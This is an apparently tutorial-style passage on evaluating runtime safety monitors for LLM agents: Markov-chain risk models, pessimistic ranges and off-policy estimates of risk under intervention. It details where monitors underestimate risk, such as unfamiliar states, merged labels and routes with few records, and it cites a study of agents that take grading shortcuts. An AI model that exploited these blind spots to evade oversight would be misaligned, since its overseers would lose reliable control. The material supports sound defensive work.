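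A risk model usually converts such a linear score *z* into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Suppose the estimate is 5% at the edge of the data, which corresponds to a score of −2.94. Five units further out, the estimate is 0.04% if the last piece slopes downwards by one per unit of distance, and 89% if it slopes upwards by one. The slope was fitted to the records near the edge, and the records contain no evidence about whether it should continue beyond them.

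More data from familiar states would not show whether a risk estimate is reliable in unfamiliar ones. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) trained a network on the sine curve between −π and π. Its average error was 0.3% inside that range and 156% between π and 3π. An identical network that received sin *x* and cos *x* as inputs, instead of *x*, had an error of 0.3% in both ranges. The two networks fitted the training data equally well and differed only in how the builder chose to represent the input.

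Aguilar and colleagues also prove a limit on what testing can achieve. Take two explanations of the data that differ by a typical amount ε within the recorded range, and *n* measurements with noise of size σ. For at least one of the two explanations, any test on those data identifies it correctly with a probability of at most

Φ(√n · ε / 2σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 1,000 measurements and a difference one-hundredth the size of the noise, this is 56%, hardly better than tossing a coin. Yet the two explanations may differ by any amount outside the range. The theorem is about measurements with bell-shaped noise, but the reason behind it applies to records of harm too. Two risk models that agree in every recorded state fit the records equally well, whatever they give elsewhere. A builder who tests a risk model on held-back runs from before the monitor was on therefore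 learns little about the states that only interventions lead to.

Straight-line extrapolation matters most for models with a few numerical inputs, such as speed and distance. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports a milder pattern for images and text. Across eight datasets, as inputs became less familiar, predictions drifted towards a constant, often close to the best single prediction that could be made without seeing the input. Kang and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliar inputs producing weaker signals in the later layers, which leaves the network's fixed terms to determine the output. The pattern has exceptions, including inputs designed to fool the network, and Kang and colleagues do not know exactly when it holds.

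What the network learned to predict determines whether that constant is cautious. In one of their tests, a correct label earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and abstaining earned 0. A standard classifier almost never abstained, but a network trained to predict these rewards abstained more often as the images became less familiar, because a blind guess among ten labels earns −3.5 points on average.

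Most recorded runs of a usable agent end well, so a risk model will tend to be permissive by default in unfamiliar states. A model that drifts towards the average of the migration records gives these states a risk of 4.6%, which is below the 10% threshold, so the monitor allows them. Predicting rewards would not change this unless a harmful run counted as more than about 21 times as bad as a clean run is good, and a 10% threshold implies a ratio of only nine to one.

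A risk model's estimate of its own uncertainty may not reveal that it has little or no data for a state. Builders often train several networks on the same records and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (2025) examines such estimates in models of the forces between atoms. When the models extrapolated far beyond their training data, the estimated uncertainty sometimes levelled off or even fell. A low estimate can therefore occur both in states similar to the training data and in states far from it.

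### ProbGuard, step by step

A monitor that counts visits to a small number of states is easier to inspect than a neural network. ProbGuard, which Wang and Wei tested on household agents and simulated cars, is one of the best documented monitors of this kind. The builder's choices affect its estimates at every step.

The first step is to describe each state by its answers to yes-or-no questions taken from a safety rule. One rule is that a household agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The questions are whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for the full ten minutes. Three answers give at most eight states, and the builder removes any that are impossible. The description leaves out everything else about the house, such as whether the pan contains water or oil.

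The builder then records runs and counts how often one state follows another. In one example, the agent turned the stove on in 31 of 184 steps from the state "stove off, agent in the kitchen", or 16.85%. The result is a **Markov chain**, a model in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. It contains only states that occurred in the recorded runs. Wang and Wei learn the chain before deployment and do not update it while the monitor is running. If an intervention leads to a state outside the chain, the monitor has no probability to look up, so the builder needs a separate rule for such states.

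Smoothing covers moves that are possible but that no run made. If the runs visited state *i* a total of *n*ᵢ times and went on to state *j* in *n*ᵢⱼ of them, and *k*ᵢ next states are possible, the estimate is

P(j | i) = (nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ).

Suppose a state has four possible next states, one of which is harm, and the runs visited it twice without harm following. The estimated chance of harm at the next step is 1/6, or 16.7%. If the builder describes the three harmless next states in more detail, splitting them into nine, the estimate falls to 1/12, or 8.3%, even though the records and the agent are the same.

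The software uses the smoothed chain to calculate the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state. The monitor intervenes when this probability is below a threshold θ, so a higher θ makes the monitor stricter. If θ is 0.9, for example, the monitor intervenes when the probability is 0.86.

ProbGuard also comes with a sample-size guarantee. Given enough data, the calculated probability is within ε of the true one with a confidence of at least 1 − δ. "Enough" means that for every state in the chain,

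nᵢ ≥ (1.1 · B)² · (2/ε²) · ln(2/δ′) · [¼ − (m − ⅔ε)²].

Here δ′ is δ divided by the number of states, and *m* is the largest distance between ½ and the observed share of any next state. *B* measures how much small errors in single moves can grow over a run. In a chain of eight states with ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05, no growth of errors (*B* = 1) and an even split between two next states, each state needs about 340 visits. With *B* = 10, it needs a hundred times as many.

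The guarantee has limits that matter after an intervention. The proof assumes that the real system and the learned chain have the same set of states, so it does not cover states missing from the records. It also applies to the agent that produced the runs, and an agent behaves differently when a monitor keeps interrupting it. An ε of 0.1 is also a wide margin when the builder's risk threshold is itself 10%.

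In the household tasks, the full guarantee would have required between 530 and 100,000 runs per task, but Wang and Wei used 30. For driving, they replaced smoothing with raw frequencies, because a simulated car stays in the same state for more than 99.9% of steps, which makes *B* about 10 million to 100 million and the full guarantee unattainable. Raw frequencies need 185 to 1,016 runs for a narrower guarantee that covers only the property being checked, and Wang and Wei again recorded 30 per scenario. This method assigns a probability of exactly zero to any move that did not occur in those runs. If no recorded path leads from a state to a collision, the estimated risk there is 0%, however few times the car was in that state.

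Even so, the driving monitor warned of every violation in the tests, in some cases more than 15 seconds ahead. With θ at 0.3, it raised no false alarms in the safe scenarios. At 0.5 it flagged 75% of them and at 0.7 all of them, so it greatly overestimated the risk in safe driving. Wang and Wei attribute the false alarms mainly to the strict thresholds and partly to estimation error. Another likely reason is that they learned the chains from scenarios chosen for producing violations, then applied them to ordinary driving.

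One response in the household results, re-prompting, lets the run continue. The monitor adds a description of the risk to the agent's prompt, and the agent plans again.

| Response | θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
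| Re-prompt | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The monitor was clearly useful with far less data than the guarantee requires, since it only has to put risky states on the right side of a threshold. But at the same threshold, re-prompting left more than five times as many unsafe runs as halting did. Some of those agents may have ignored the warning, while others may have changed course and reached states where the chain's risk estimates were too low. The published totals do not separate these cases, and only the second would be a fault of the risk model.

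### When a familiar label hides an unfamiliar situation

When a state has its own count, a reader can see how little data there is. Merging the state with a common one hides this. Suppose the migration team gives the usual route and the detour a single label, "does not change the live database". That label has 8 harms in 810 runs, an estimate of 1.0% with an upper bound of 1.8%. The detour now appears to be one of the best-supported states in the records, though only ten of the 810 runs took it. If the detour's true risk is 30%, the real risk under this label rises to 6.8% once the monitor sends a fifth of all runs down it.

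*SafetyDrift* merges states on a larger scale. Dhodapkar and Pishori use 12 rules to sort 60 combinations of facts into five risk levels. The "mild" level includes an agent that has only read a sensitive file and is one outgoing email away from a violation. It also includes an agent that has saved an internal document to a file, though this agent would usually have to read something sensitive before it could commit a violation. The monitor gives both agents the same risk estimate.

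The risk estimate comes from 2,375 moves in 285 of the 357 runs. The pooled model gives mild states a higher risk than critical ones because an agent at the mild level moves directly to a violation in 13% of steps, compared with 7% at the critical level. An agent at the critical level otherwise nearly always stays there, so its chance of a violation within five steps is 1 − 0.93⁵ ≈ 30%, compared with 46.3% from the mild level.

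Those percentages reflect the mix of tasks, since mild states came disproportionately from communication runs. All 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs ended in a violation, compared with only 4 of the 90 system administration runs and 2 of the 67 debugging runs. In the pooled model, "mild" is therefore partly a sign that the agent is about to send something to someone. Within each kind of task, the higher levels carry the higher risks, as expected.

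A pooled estimate becomes wrong when the mix of runs changes, even if the risk in each kind of run stays the same. Suppose a mild state has a risk of 85% in communication runs and 5% in system administration runs. An even mix gives a pooled risk of 45%. If the monitor stops most communication runs before they reach the mild state, so that they make up only a tenth of the runs that reach it, the true pooled risk is 13%, but the table still gives 45%. An intervention that shifted the mix the other way would make the table's estimate too low.

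Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor avoids much of this by using a separate chain for each kind of task. Its detection rate was 94.7% (95% interval 83% to 99%) and its false-alarm rate was 11.8% (5% to 27%). The intervals are wide because there were only 72 test runs. No monitor intervened in these recorded runs, so the rates do not measure how well the monitor performs after a warning or a block.

Finer descriptions need more data. With five levels, predictions of the next level improved little beyond about 200 runs, but Dhodapkar and Pishori expect the 60-state version to keep benefiting from more. A builder has to choose between broad labels, which may hide an unfamiliar situation, and narrow ones, which have few records each but make that shortage visible.

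A measurement from inside the model can mislead in the same way. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, monitored a score calculated from a language model's internal activity. A high score indicates a tendency to exploit flaws in how the model's work is graded. Their agents played a text-based household game with added shortcuts, such as choosing an easy grader. The version of the Qwen model with the highest average score was not the one that took shortcuts most often. A high score matters mainly when a shortcut is available. Adding the context and the model's uncertainty about its next word to the score greatly improved predictions of bad actions in general, but the context added almost nothing to predictions of shortcuts specifically. If an intervention moves an agent to a setting with more shortcuts, the same score may indicate more risk than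 it did before.

### How choosing the lowest estimate selects for errors

Some monitors do more than block an action: they choose what happens next, usually by picking the alternative with the lowest estimated risk. Suppose there are five alternative routes, each with a true risk of 10% and ten recorded runs. The chance that a given route shows no harm is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%. The chance that at least one of the five shows none is

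1 − (1 − 0.9¹⁰)⁵ ≈ 88%.

The monitor will pick such a route and report a risk of 0%. Averaged over all possible records, the chosen route has an estimated risk of about 1.2% and a true risk of 10%. Each of the five estimates is correct on average, and the error comes entirely from choosing the lowest. The error grows with the number of alternatives. The same error occurs when a planner searches an overconfident model of the world for the plan that looks best.

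In the migration example, a monitor that chose by raw frequency would prefer the detour (0%) to the usual route (1.0%). Smoothing reverses the order, giving 8.3% for the detour and 1.1% for the usual route. Upper bounds also reverse it, giving 25.9% and 1.8%. Both methods favour the alternative with more runs. When all the alternatives have the same number of runs, neither method can change the order, but both raise the risk estimate for the chosen route.

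Upper bounds also need adjusting when several must hold at once. Each 95% bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so there is up to a 25% chance that at least one of five is too low. The builder can use a 99% bound for each to be 95% confident in all five. For a route with no harm in ten runs, that raises the bound from 25.9% to 36.9%.

A threshold selects for errors too, even when the monitor doesn't affect where the agent goes. If a state has a true risk of 20% and ten recorded visits, there is a 38% chance that the records contain at most one harm, in which case the raw estimate is 10% or less and the monitor allows the state. With 190 visits, the chance of an estimate that low is less than one in a thousand. The states that a monitor wrongly allows will therefore mainly be those with few records.

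### Ranges in place of single probabilities

A robust Markov model has a range for each move between states instead of a single probability. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, learn such ranges from simulated runs. Each range starts out covering nearly everything from 0 to 1. If the runs visit a state *N* times and make a particular move in *k* of them, each end of that move's range shifts to

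(w × old end + k) / (w + N),

where *w* is the weight of the starting range, measured in visits.

With a starting range of 1% to 99% and a weight of 5, the formula gives a risk of harm of 1.0% to 1.6% for the usual migration route, 19.5% to 22.0% for the direct route, and 0.3% to 33% for the detour. The wide range for the detour reflects the lack of data on it.

Skurka and colleagues' monitor outputs the highest risk that any combination of probabilities within the ranges would produce. Acting on the worst risk that the data leave plausible is called **pessimism**. They compare their monitor with an ideal one that is given the true probabilities and makes the best possible estimate from the same noisy observations. They call a monitor **cautious** if its estimate is never below the ideal monitor's. If every range contains the true probability, their monitor is cautious, because the true model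 is among those it maximizes over.

Ranges still depend on a builder's assumptions, although they make those assumptions easier to see. With unlimited data the ranges close in on the true values, but with ten runs their width depends heavily on the starting weight. If the weight is 1 instead of 5, the detour's range ends at 9%. A monitor with a 10% threshold would then allow the detour, even if its true risk were 20%.

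In simulations, the method mostly worked as intended. In a task where one robot avoids another, a monitor with single probabilities underestimated the risk in almost half of the test runs, though usually by little, while the monitor with ranges almost never underestimated it. The difference was larger in a test built around states that runs very rarely reach, which is the closest test to what happens when an intervention sends an agent into an unfamiliar state. There, the single-probability monitor rated some high-risk situations as low risk, while the other monitor's ranges stayed wide and its risk estimates stayed high.

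Like the others, this method can fail when states differ in ways the monitor cannot observe. When Skurka and colleagues withheld some of the facts that define a state in a simulated board game, the monitor with ranges also underestimated the risk in some runs. Every learned monitor was far from the ideal one in the largest airport simulations, which have more than 10,000 states.

A cautious monitor usually raises more false alarms than an ideal one. Its estimate is never below the ideal estimate, so at the same threshold it flags everything the ideal monitor would flag, and usually more. The increase was modest in most of the simulations, but those runs seldom entered the states with wide ranges. Alarms will become more frequent once a monitor's own interventions regularly send agents into those states. In the migration example, a monitor that uses the top of the range blocks the direct route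 at 22% and then the detour at 33%. Unless the agent returns to the usual route, a fifth of all migrations remain unfinished, even if the detour is perfectly safe.

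## Estimating the risk of monitored runs from unmonitored records

Before switching on a monitor, a team wants to know how often the agent will cause harm with the monitor running, but the team only has records of unmonitored runs. **Off-policy evaluation** uses data gathered under one policy to estimate how another would perform. Here the data come from the agent acting alone, and the policy to evaluate is the agent and monitor together.

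### What a replay test measures

The simplest way to test a monitor is to feed it recorded runs step by step and note where it would have intervened. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor for LLM agents this way in *Automata from Agent Traces*. They reduced each run to a sequence of activities, such as searching, editing and submitting, and used 1,600 runs of SWE-agent, which repairs software, to learn which activities follow which. The monitor raises an alarm when the agent cycles through the same states too often or stays in one state for five steps.

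Of the 400 other runs used for testing, 84.3% had failed. The monitor flagged 95.5% of the failed runs (its recall), and 85.9% of the runs it flagged had failed (its precision). On average, the alarm came 32% of the way through a run. The recall and precision look good mainly because most runs fail. They imply that the monitor also flagged about 53 of the 63 successful runs. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.904, lower than the 0.914 it would have scored by flagging every run.

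All these figures compare the monitor's alarms with what the agent did when nobody interrupted it. That is nearly enough to evaluate a monitor that halts runs, because a halted run takes no further steps and any harms recorded after the alarm can be left out. Cho and colleagues can therefore fairly say that halting would have saved 16,711 steps. But they also suggest resetting the agent automatically at a stricter threshold, which caught 11.3% of failures with no false alarms. A reset agent starts again and takes steps that no recording contains, so nobody knows how many steps a reset would save or whether the new attempt would go better.

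In the migration example, a replay would flag the 190 runs on the direct route, 38 of which ended in harm. The replay leaves out any harm on the detour, so it doesn't show that the monitor would reduce the number of harms by 38. If the detour has a 30% risk of harm, about 57 of the redirected runs would end in harm. *SafetyDrift*'s detection rate also leaves out harm that follows an intervention.

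A statistical guarantee on the alarms does not remove this limit. In *Learn then Bet*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) learn readable rules for when to interrupt an agent, such as "the agent repeated an action and the tool call failed". Their computer-checked proofs limit how often the rules interrupt a run that did not need it or miss one that did. Whether a run needed intervention depends on how it would have ended if left alone. The proofs also assume that recorded and future runs of the same kind do not differ systematically. This is reasonable up to the first alarm, but if the run continues, the assumption does not cover a second alarm in the same run.

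In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict whether an agent would fail its task, then tested it as a monitor on recordings and in live runs. On held-out recordings, it ranked a failing case above a successful one about 94% of the time. In live runs, the monitor either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or added a warning to the agent's context. On a set of question-answering tasks, the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, fell from 64.0% to 38.5% even with the best version of the intervention. GLM-4.7 stayed at 70.3%, and Qwen-3-8B fell from 57.0% to 54.7%. On simulated household tasks, where Qwen rarely succeeded, its success rate rose from 5.8% to 8.6%.

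Let *p* be the share of tasks that the agent fails without the monitor. Let *r* be the share of those failures that become successes with the monitor on, and *d* the share of successes that become failures. Then

change in success rate = p · r − (1 − p) · d.

A replay gives *p*, but *r* and *d* depend on what the agent does after an intervention. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that intervening only in runs that were going to fail would have raised success on the question-answering tasks by 4.0 to 7.7 percentage points, so better prediction would have helped only a little. Qwen's success rate was 51.0% with the monitor and 49.0% with random interventions at the same rate and threshold, so most of the damage came from interrupting at all. Nearly all the disruptions followed interventions in the agent's first two steps, when it often already had the right answer and then abandoned it.

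These experiments measured task success, and a monitor that lowers success may still prevent harm. But the same formula applies to harm, where the two unknowns are how many harmful runs the monitor makes harmless and how many harmless runs it makes harmful.

### Reweighting the recorded runs

Importance weighting estimates the risk of monitored runs by giving more weight to the kinds of recorded runs that monitoring will make more common, and less to the others.

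With the monitor off, the probability of a run is the probability of its starting state multiplied, at each step, by π(*a* | *s*) for the agent's action and *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) for the environment's response. With the monitor on, πᴹ replaces π and everything else stays the same. Dividing one probability by the other cancels the environment's part and leaves the run's **importance weight**:

w = Πₜ πᴹ(aₜ | sₜ) / π(aₜ | sₜ).

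Let *H* be 1 if a run ends in harm and 0 if it does not. The risk with the monitor on is

Σ pᴹ(run) · H = Σ p(run) · [pᴹ(run) / p(run)] · H,

where the sums are over all possible runs. The right-hand side is the average of *w* · *H* over unmonitored runs, so the team can estimate it from *n* records as (1/*n*) Σ *wᵢHᵢ*. It needs the action probabilities with and without the monitor, but no model of the environment.

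For a safety filter, the ratio at each step follows from the formula for πᴹ:

πᴹ(a | s) / π(a | s) = A(s, a) + B(s) · φ(a | s) / π(a | s).

In states where the filter never blocks anything, the ratio is 1. In the migration example, the filter blocks the direct route, which the agent proposes in 19% of runs, and the fallback is always the detour. The weights are therefore 1 for the usual route, 0 for the direct route, and 1 + 0.19 / 0.01 = 20 for the detour. The estimated risk is

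(8 × 1 + 38 × 0 + 0 × 20) / 1,000 = 0.8%.

Ten records now represent a fifth of all monitored runs. Their estimated risk would be 2.8% if one of those ten recorded runs had ended in harm, and 4.8% if two had. With two harms, the monitor would appear to make no difference, because the recorded risk with the monitor off would also rise, from 4.6% to 4.8%.

The **effective sample size** is a standard measure of how much information uneven weights leave:

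(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ² = 1,000² / (800 × 1² + 10 × 20²) ≈ 208.

The weighted records are about as informative as 208 runs recorded with the monitor on. This is a rough estimate because the formula uses only the weights, not where the harms occur.

Both sets of probabilities can be hard to obtain for a language-model agent. The original probabilities require the model's own scores for the text it produced, which many commercial models don't provide. After a block, the agent chooses its next action, so the team must measure how often it takes the detour. The weight of 20 is correct only if it always does. If only 109 of the 190 blocked runs took the detour, the weight would be about 12. The team can estimate this rate with fairly little computation by adding the refusal to recorded contexts and sampling the agent's next action without carrying it out.

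### When the records lack an action

Importance weighting works only if the records can contain everything the monitored agent does. This is the **support condition**: in every state that monitored runs reach,

if πᴹ(a | s) > 0, then π(a | s) > 0.

Suppose the unmonitored agent never takes the detour, so the ten runs that previously took it take the direct route instead. The monitor still sends a fifth of all runs down the detour, but the records contain no such runs. The weighted estimate is again 0.8%, although the true risk is 0.8% + 0.2*q*, where *q* is the risk on the detour. Since *q* can be anything from 0% to 100%, the records are consistent with any true risk from 0.8% to 20.8%.

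*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) analyses this problem for single decisions, such as which film to recommend. It proves that plain importance weighting is wrong by exactly the expected outcome of the unsupported actions, because it implicitly counts that outcome as zero. More data of the same kind will not correct this error.

The meaning of a zero score therefore matters a great deal. When Sachdeva and colleagues scored outcomes from 0 to 1, zero was the worst possible result, so weighting cautiously treated missing actions as the worst case. When they shifted the scale to run from −1 to 0, zero became the best result, and policies learned with plain weighting did much worse. Risk estimates have the same problem as the shifted scale, and it is dangerous there because a harm score of zero means that nothing went wrong, so weighting treats missing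 actions as harmless.

A team can turn this into a check by also estimating the probability of no harm. Without records of the detour, the weighted estimate of no harm is 792 / 1,000 = 79.2%. Adding the 0.8% risk of harm gives only 80%, and the missing 20% is the share of monitored runs outside the support. Sachdeva and colleagues prove the general result that the mean weight and the unsupported share add up to 1 on average.

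The check is approximate because the mean weight also varies by chance. If the agent takes the detour in 1% of runs, the standard deviation of the mean weight over 1,000 records is about 0.06, so a mean weight of 0.94 is not evidence of missing support. Rare actions are a bigger problem. If the agent took the detour once in 10,000 runs, the support condition would hold, but 1,000 records would contain no detour about 90% of the time. The team should also treat the detour as unsupported when it is missing from the records for this reason.

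Whether the condition holds also depends on how the team describes a state. The weight of 20 is the same whether a run chose the detour or was sent there. If the state includes the number of blocks so far, 19% of monitored runs lie outside the support. Any block or warning that stays in an agent's context creates this problem, even if the agent's next action is common.

### Weights over many interventions

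The weight of a whole run is a product of ratios, so it can become extreme when the monitor intervenes repeatedly. Suppose a run contains three independent choices like the one in the migration example. A recorded run that took the detour all three times has a weight of 20³ = 8,000, but only one unmonitored run in a million takes it all three times.

For a single choice, the average squared weight is

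0.80 × 1² + 0.19 × 0² + 0.01 × 20² = 4.8.

The effective sample size is about 1,000 / 4.8 = 208. With *k* choices, it is about 1,000 / 4.8ᵏ, which gives 43 for two choices, 9 for three and 2 for four.

In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) measured how extreme the weights become for real language-model agents. They compared agents on four sets of tasks, including online shopping and household chores, using records from other agents. The weights of individual runs spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs prevents extremely large estimates, but on long tasks a single run then almost entirely determined the result.

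Those agents differed from one another throughout the task, whereas a monitored agent has a ratio of 1 wherever the monitor leaves its actions and context unchanged. The weights may therefore be usable if the monitor intervenes once or twice per run, but they will not be if it intervenes at every tenth step of a long task.

### Weights for single steps

A team can avoid the long products by weighting individual steps instead of whole runs. If *d*(*s*) and *d*ᴹ(*s*) are the frequencies of a state with the monitor off and on, a recorded step gets the weight

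[dᴹ(s) / d(s)] · [πᴹ(a | s) / π(a | s)].

Suppose the agent returns to the same state before each of four route choices. It then reaches that state equally often with the monitor on or off. No step has a weight above 20, and each choice keeps an effective sample size of 208. The team adds up the estimated harm from the four choices, so no single recorded run has to contain four detours.

To estimate the risk of monitored runs from unmonitored records, the team needs records of every state and action those runs reach, though not necessarily in the same combinations. The description of a state must also include everything that affects later risk, so that it makes no difference how the agent got there. An agent with three refusals in its context is not in the state it was in before them, and treating the two states as the same hides the effect the team is trying to measure.

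The team also has to estimate *d*ᴹ without having run the monitored agent. It can calculate these frequencies step by step from the recorded moves, but it needs a model to supply any missing moves.

### Estimates from a learned model

A model-based estimate replaces the missing runs with simulated ones. The team learns from the records how the environment responds to each action, runs the monitored agent in this model, and counts the harms. A related method, fitted evaluation, works backwards from the end of a task and learns the future risk of each state and action directly. Both methods work without weights and give an estimate even where there are no data, but they assume that the model extrapolates correctly there.

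Liu and colleagues built a model of this kind for language-model agents. After each action, it generates a numerical representation of the next observation, which the agent reads before acting again. They scored how well the method ranked agents, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation to the true one. The model scored 0.82 on average. Fitted evaluation scored 0.10, plain importance weighting −0.61, and weighting divided by the sum of the weights 0.48, though numerical ties produced some of that last figure.

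This is the most promising result for language-model agents so far, but it is weak evidence that such a model could estimate a monitor's effect. Most of the rankings contained only five versions of one agent, which differed in how often they acted at random. In one setting, the 95% interval ran from −0.91 to 1.00. Even a correct ranking does not show whether the risk is 1% or 10%. The model learned to produce observations like those in its records, and it was not tested on agents whose behaviour lay completely outside those records. A model trained on unmonitored runs has no examples of how a task continues after a monitor blocks an action.

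A **doubly robust** estimate combines a model with importance weights. For a single decision, it is

(1/n) Σᵢ { Σₐ πᴹ(a | sᵢ) · ĝ(sᵢ, a) + wᵢ · [Hᵢ − ĝ(sᵢ, aᵢ)] },

where *ĝ* is the model's estimate of the risk. The first part is the model's prediction for the monitored agent. The second corrects it by the weighted difference between what happened in the records and what the model predicted. If the support condition holds, the estimate is right on average when either the weights or the model is right.

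Suppose a poor model gives every route the overall average risk of 4.6%. With the ordinary migration records, the correction is −3.8 percentage points, which brings the estimate to 0.8%. If the detour never occurs in the records, the correction is only −2.9 points and the estimate is 1.7%, because the records correct the model's error on the usual route but leave its 4.6% estimate for the detour unchanged.

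| Method | Detour recorded ten times | Detour never recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weights | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Model with the same risk for every route | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| Model with separate, smoothed counts | 2.6% | 10.9% |
| Doubly robust, with the 4.6% model | 0.8% | 1.7% |

The estimates in the last column range from 0.8% to 10.9% because each method assumes a different risk for the detour, and the records cannot show which is right. Similarly, in experiments by Sachdeva and colleagues, doubly robust estimates did well when the model was good but got substantially worse as the researchers removed inputs that the model needed.

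A doubly robust estimate over several steps usually still contains products of weights. In Liu and colleagues' tests, it scored −0.15 on average.

### How errors grow over many steps

A risk model usually describes states by features, such as the type of tool in use or the sensitivity of the data. Even when the records cover all of a new state's features, the model's estimates can be badly wrong over many steps.

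In *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) assumed that the value of every policy is exactly a weighted sum of *D* known features and that the data cover every feature direction as evenly as possible. They proved that even under these very favourable conditions, evaluating a policy over *H* steps can require on the order of (*D*/2)ᴴ records, whatever method the builder uses.

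Their proof uses one state at each step that never occurs in the data. This state's features combine those of *m* = *D*/2 recorded states, where *D* is the number of features. They are scaled so that estimating the missing state's value from the recorded states' values can multiply an error by √*m*. The error then carries over to the step before, where it is multiplied again. With eight features, *m* is 4 and the error doubles at each step, so after ten steps it is 1,024 times as large. Offsetting this takes on the order of a million records for ten steps and a trillion for 20.

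Wang and colleagues constructed this worst case deliberately, and an ordinary monitor may do much better. They also prove that the error stays limited if the data are close enough to what the evaluated policy would encounter. Their bound grows with a product that has one factor per step. Each factor measures how much more weight some combination of features has under the policy than in the data. Over twenty steps, factors of 1.1 multiply to 6.7, and factors of 2 to about a million. If each route is a separate feature, the detour alone contributes a factor of 20, because the monitor raises the detour's share from 1% to 20%.

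Stronger assumptions about the features can also prevent the growth. A table with a separate entry for every state satisfies these assumptions, but the records must then include every state to cover all the features.

### Adding a margin for missing data

A pessimistic estimate adds a margin to the risk wherever data are scarce. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, use such margins to learn a policy from fixed data. They work backwards from the last step and lower each action's estimated value by a margin wide enough to cover the estimation error with high probability. They prove that the resulting policy falls short of the best one by at most twice the expected sum of the margins on the actions the best policy would take, so the bound does not grow when data on other actions are scarce.

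Evaluating a given monitor is a different task, but the same calculation works with the sign reversed. Let *r̂ₕ*(*s*, *a*) be the estimated risk from step *h* onwards, calculated with the upper bounds already found for step *h* + 1. The bound for step *h* is

Uₕ(s, a) = min{1, r̂ₕ(s, a) + Γₕ(s, a)}.

As long as all the margins are wide enough, *U* is never below the true risk.

In the migration example, a 97.5% bound for each route gives at least 95% confidence in both. The bounds are 1.96% for the usual route and 30.8% for the detour, so the upper bound for monitored runs is

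0.80 × 1.96% + 0.20 × 30.8% ≈ 7.7%.

By comparison, 208 ordinary runs with two harms would give an upper bound of about 3%. The effective sample size makes the estimate look more certain than it is, because nearly all the uncertainty is about a route with ten records. The best estimate of the risk with the monitor on is 0.8%, but the upper bound of 7.7% is higher than the 4.6% risk with the monitor off, so these records do not establish that the monitor reduces harm.

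Without any records of the detour, the margin has to allow for any risk up to 100%, and the upper bound is 21.4%. Margins also add up over a run, so at five percentage points per step the bound reaches 100% within 20 steps and, though still correct, is no longer useful.

### What to report and when to run a trial

The team should first decide what counts as a state, including any blocks or warnings the monitor has issued so far. It then calculates the weights and reports the estimated risk together with the effective sample size, the share of monitored runs outside the support, and the worst-case bounds. The table shows these results for the migration records under two definitions of a state.

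| Quantity | Route only | Route and number of blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk, counting missing runs as harmless | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Effective sample size | 208 | 810 |
| Share of monitored runs outside the support | 0% | 19% |
| Range if missing runs could have any risk | 0.8% | 0.8% to 19.8% |
| 95% upper bound, including chance variation | 7.7% | 20.4% |

Both columns give the same estimated risk, but the column with less relevant data has the higher effective sample size. This happens because runs outside the support have no records to weight, so the calculation leaves them out. A team that reported only these two figures would conclude that the more detailed description had improved the evidence.

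"Route only" can reasonably describe a safety filter that silently replaces an action with one the agent often takes anyway. If the agent reads a refusal and then decides what to do, the team should include the number of blocks unless it has evidence that the refusal makes no difference.

When every intervention leads outside the support, the worst-case bounds can never show that the monitor helps, because the worst case for the replacement runs is a risk of 100%, and the blocked runs' risk can't be higher than that. Here it was 20%. The team needs another way to bound the risk of the replacement runs. For example, if engineers could establish that at most 10% of redirected detours would corrupt records, the upper bound with the monitor on would be 0.8% + 0.19 × 10% = 2.7%, below the 4.6% risk with the monitor off.

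The team needs a trial with the monitor on if it has no such limit, if the upper bound is above the risk it is willing to accept, if a few runs carry most of the weight, or if it cannot obtain the action probabilities. A simulation is the safer place to start, provided that it can respond to the new actions and does not just replay recorded responses.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, each run with the monitor off and on. In their 50-task pilot on household tasks, Qwen failed 89% of the time without the monitor. The monitor recovered 12% of the failures and disrupted 56% of the successes, so the expected change was

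0.89 × 12% − 0.11 × 56% ≈ +4.5 percentage points.

The best statistically significant gain in the full test of 202 tasks was 2.8 points. The pilot correctly predicted the direction of the effect, but only about five in every 50 tasks succeeded without the monitor, so the disruption rate is uncertain. As with state frequencies, running the unmonitored agent twice shows how much of the apparent effect is chance. Vasudev and colleagues did not test whether a pilot on one kind of task predicts results on another, and they expect it would not do so reliably.

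A pilot large enough to reveal a big change in task success may be too small to measure a rare harm. The migration team mainly needs to know whether the detour's risk after a block is below the break-even level of 20%. Fourteen blocked runs without harm would put the 95% upper bound on that risk below 20%. Because the monitor blocks 19% of runs, collecting 14 would take about 74 trial migrations on copies of real databases.

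## Detecting that a state is unfamiliar

A risk model that keeps a count or a range for each state shows where it lacks data. Most other risk models return a single number, so the builder needs a separate detector that scores how much the current state differs from the records and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

### What the scores measure

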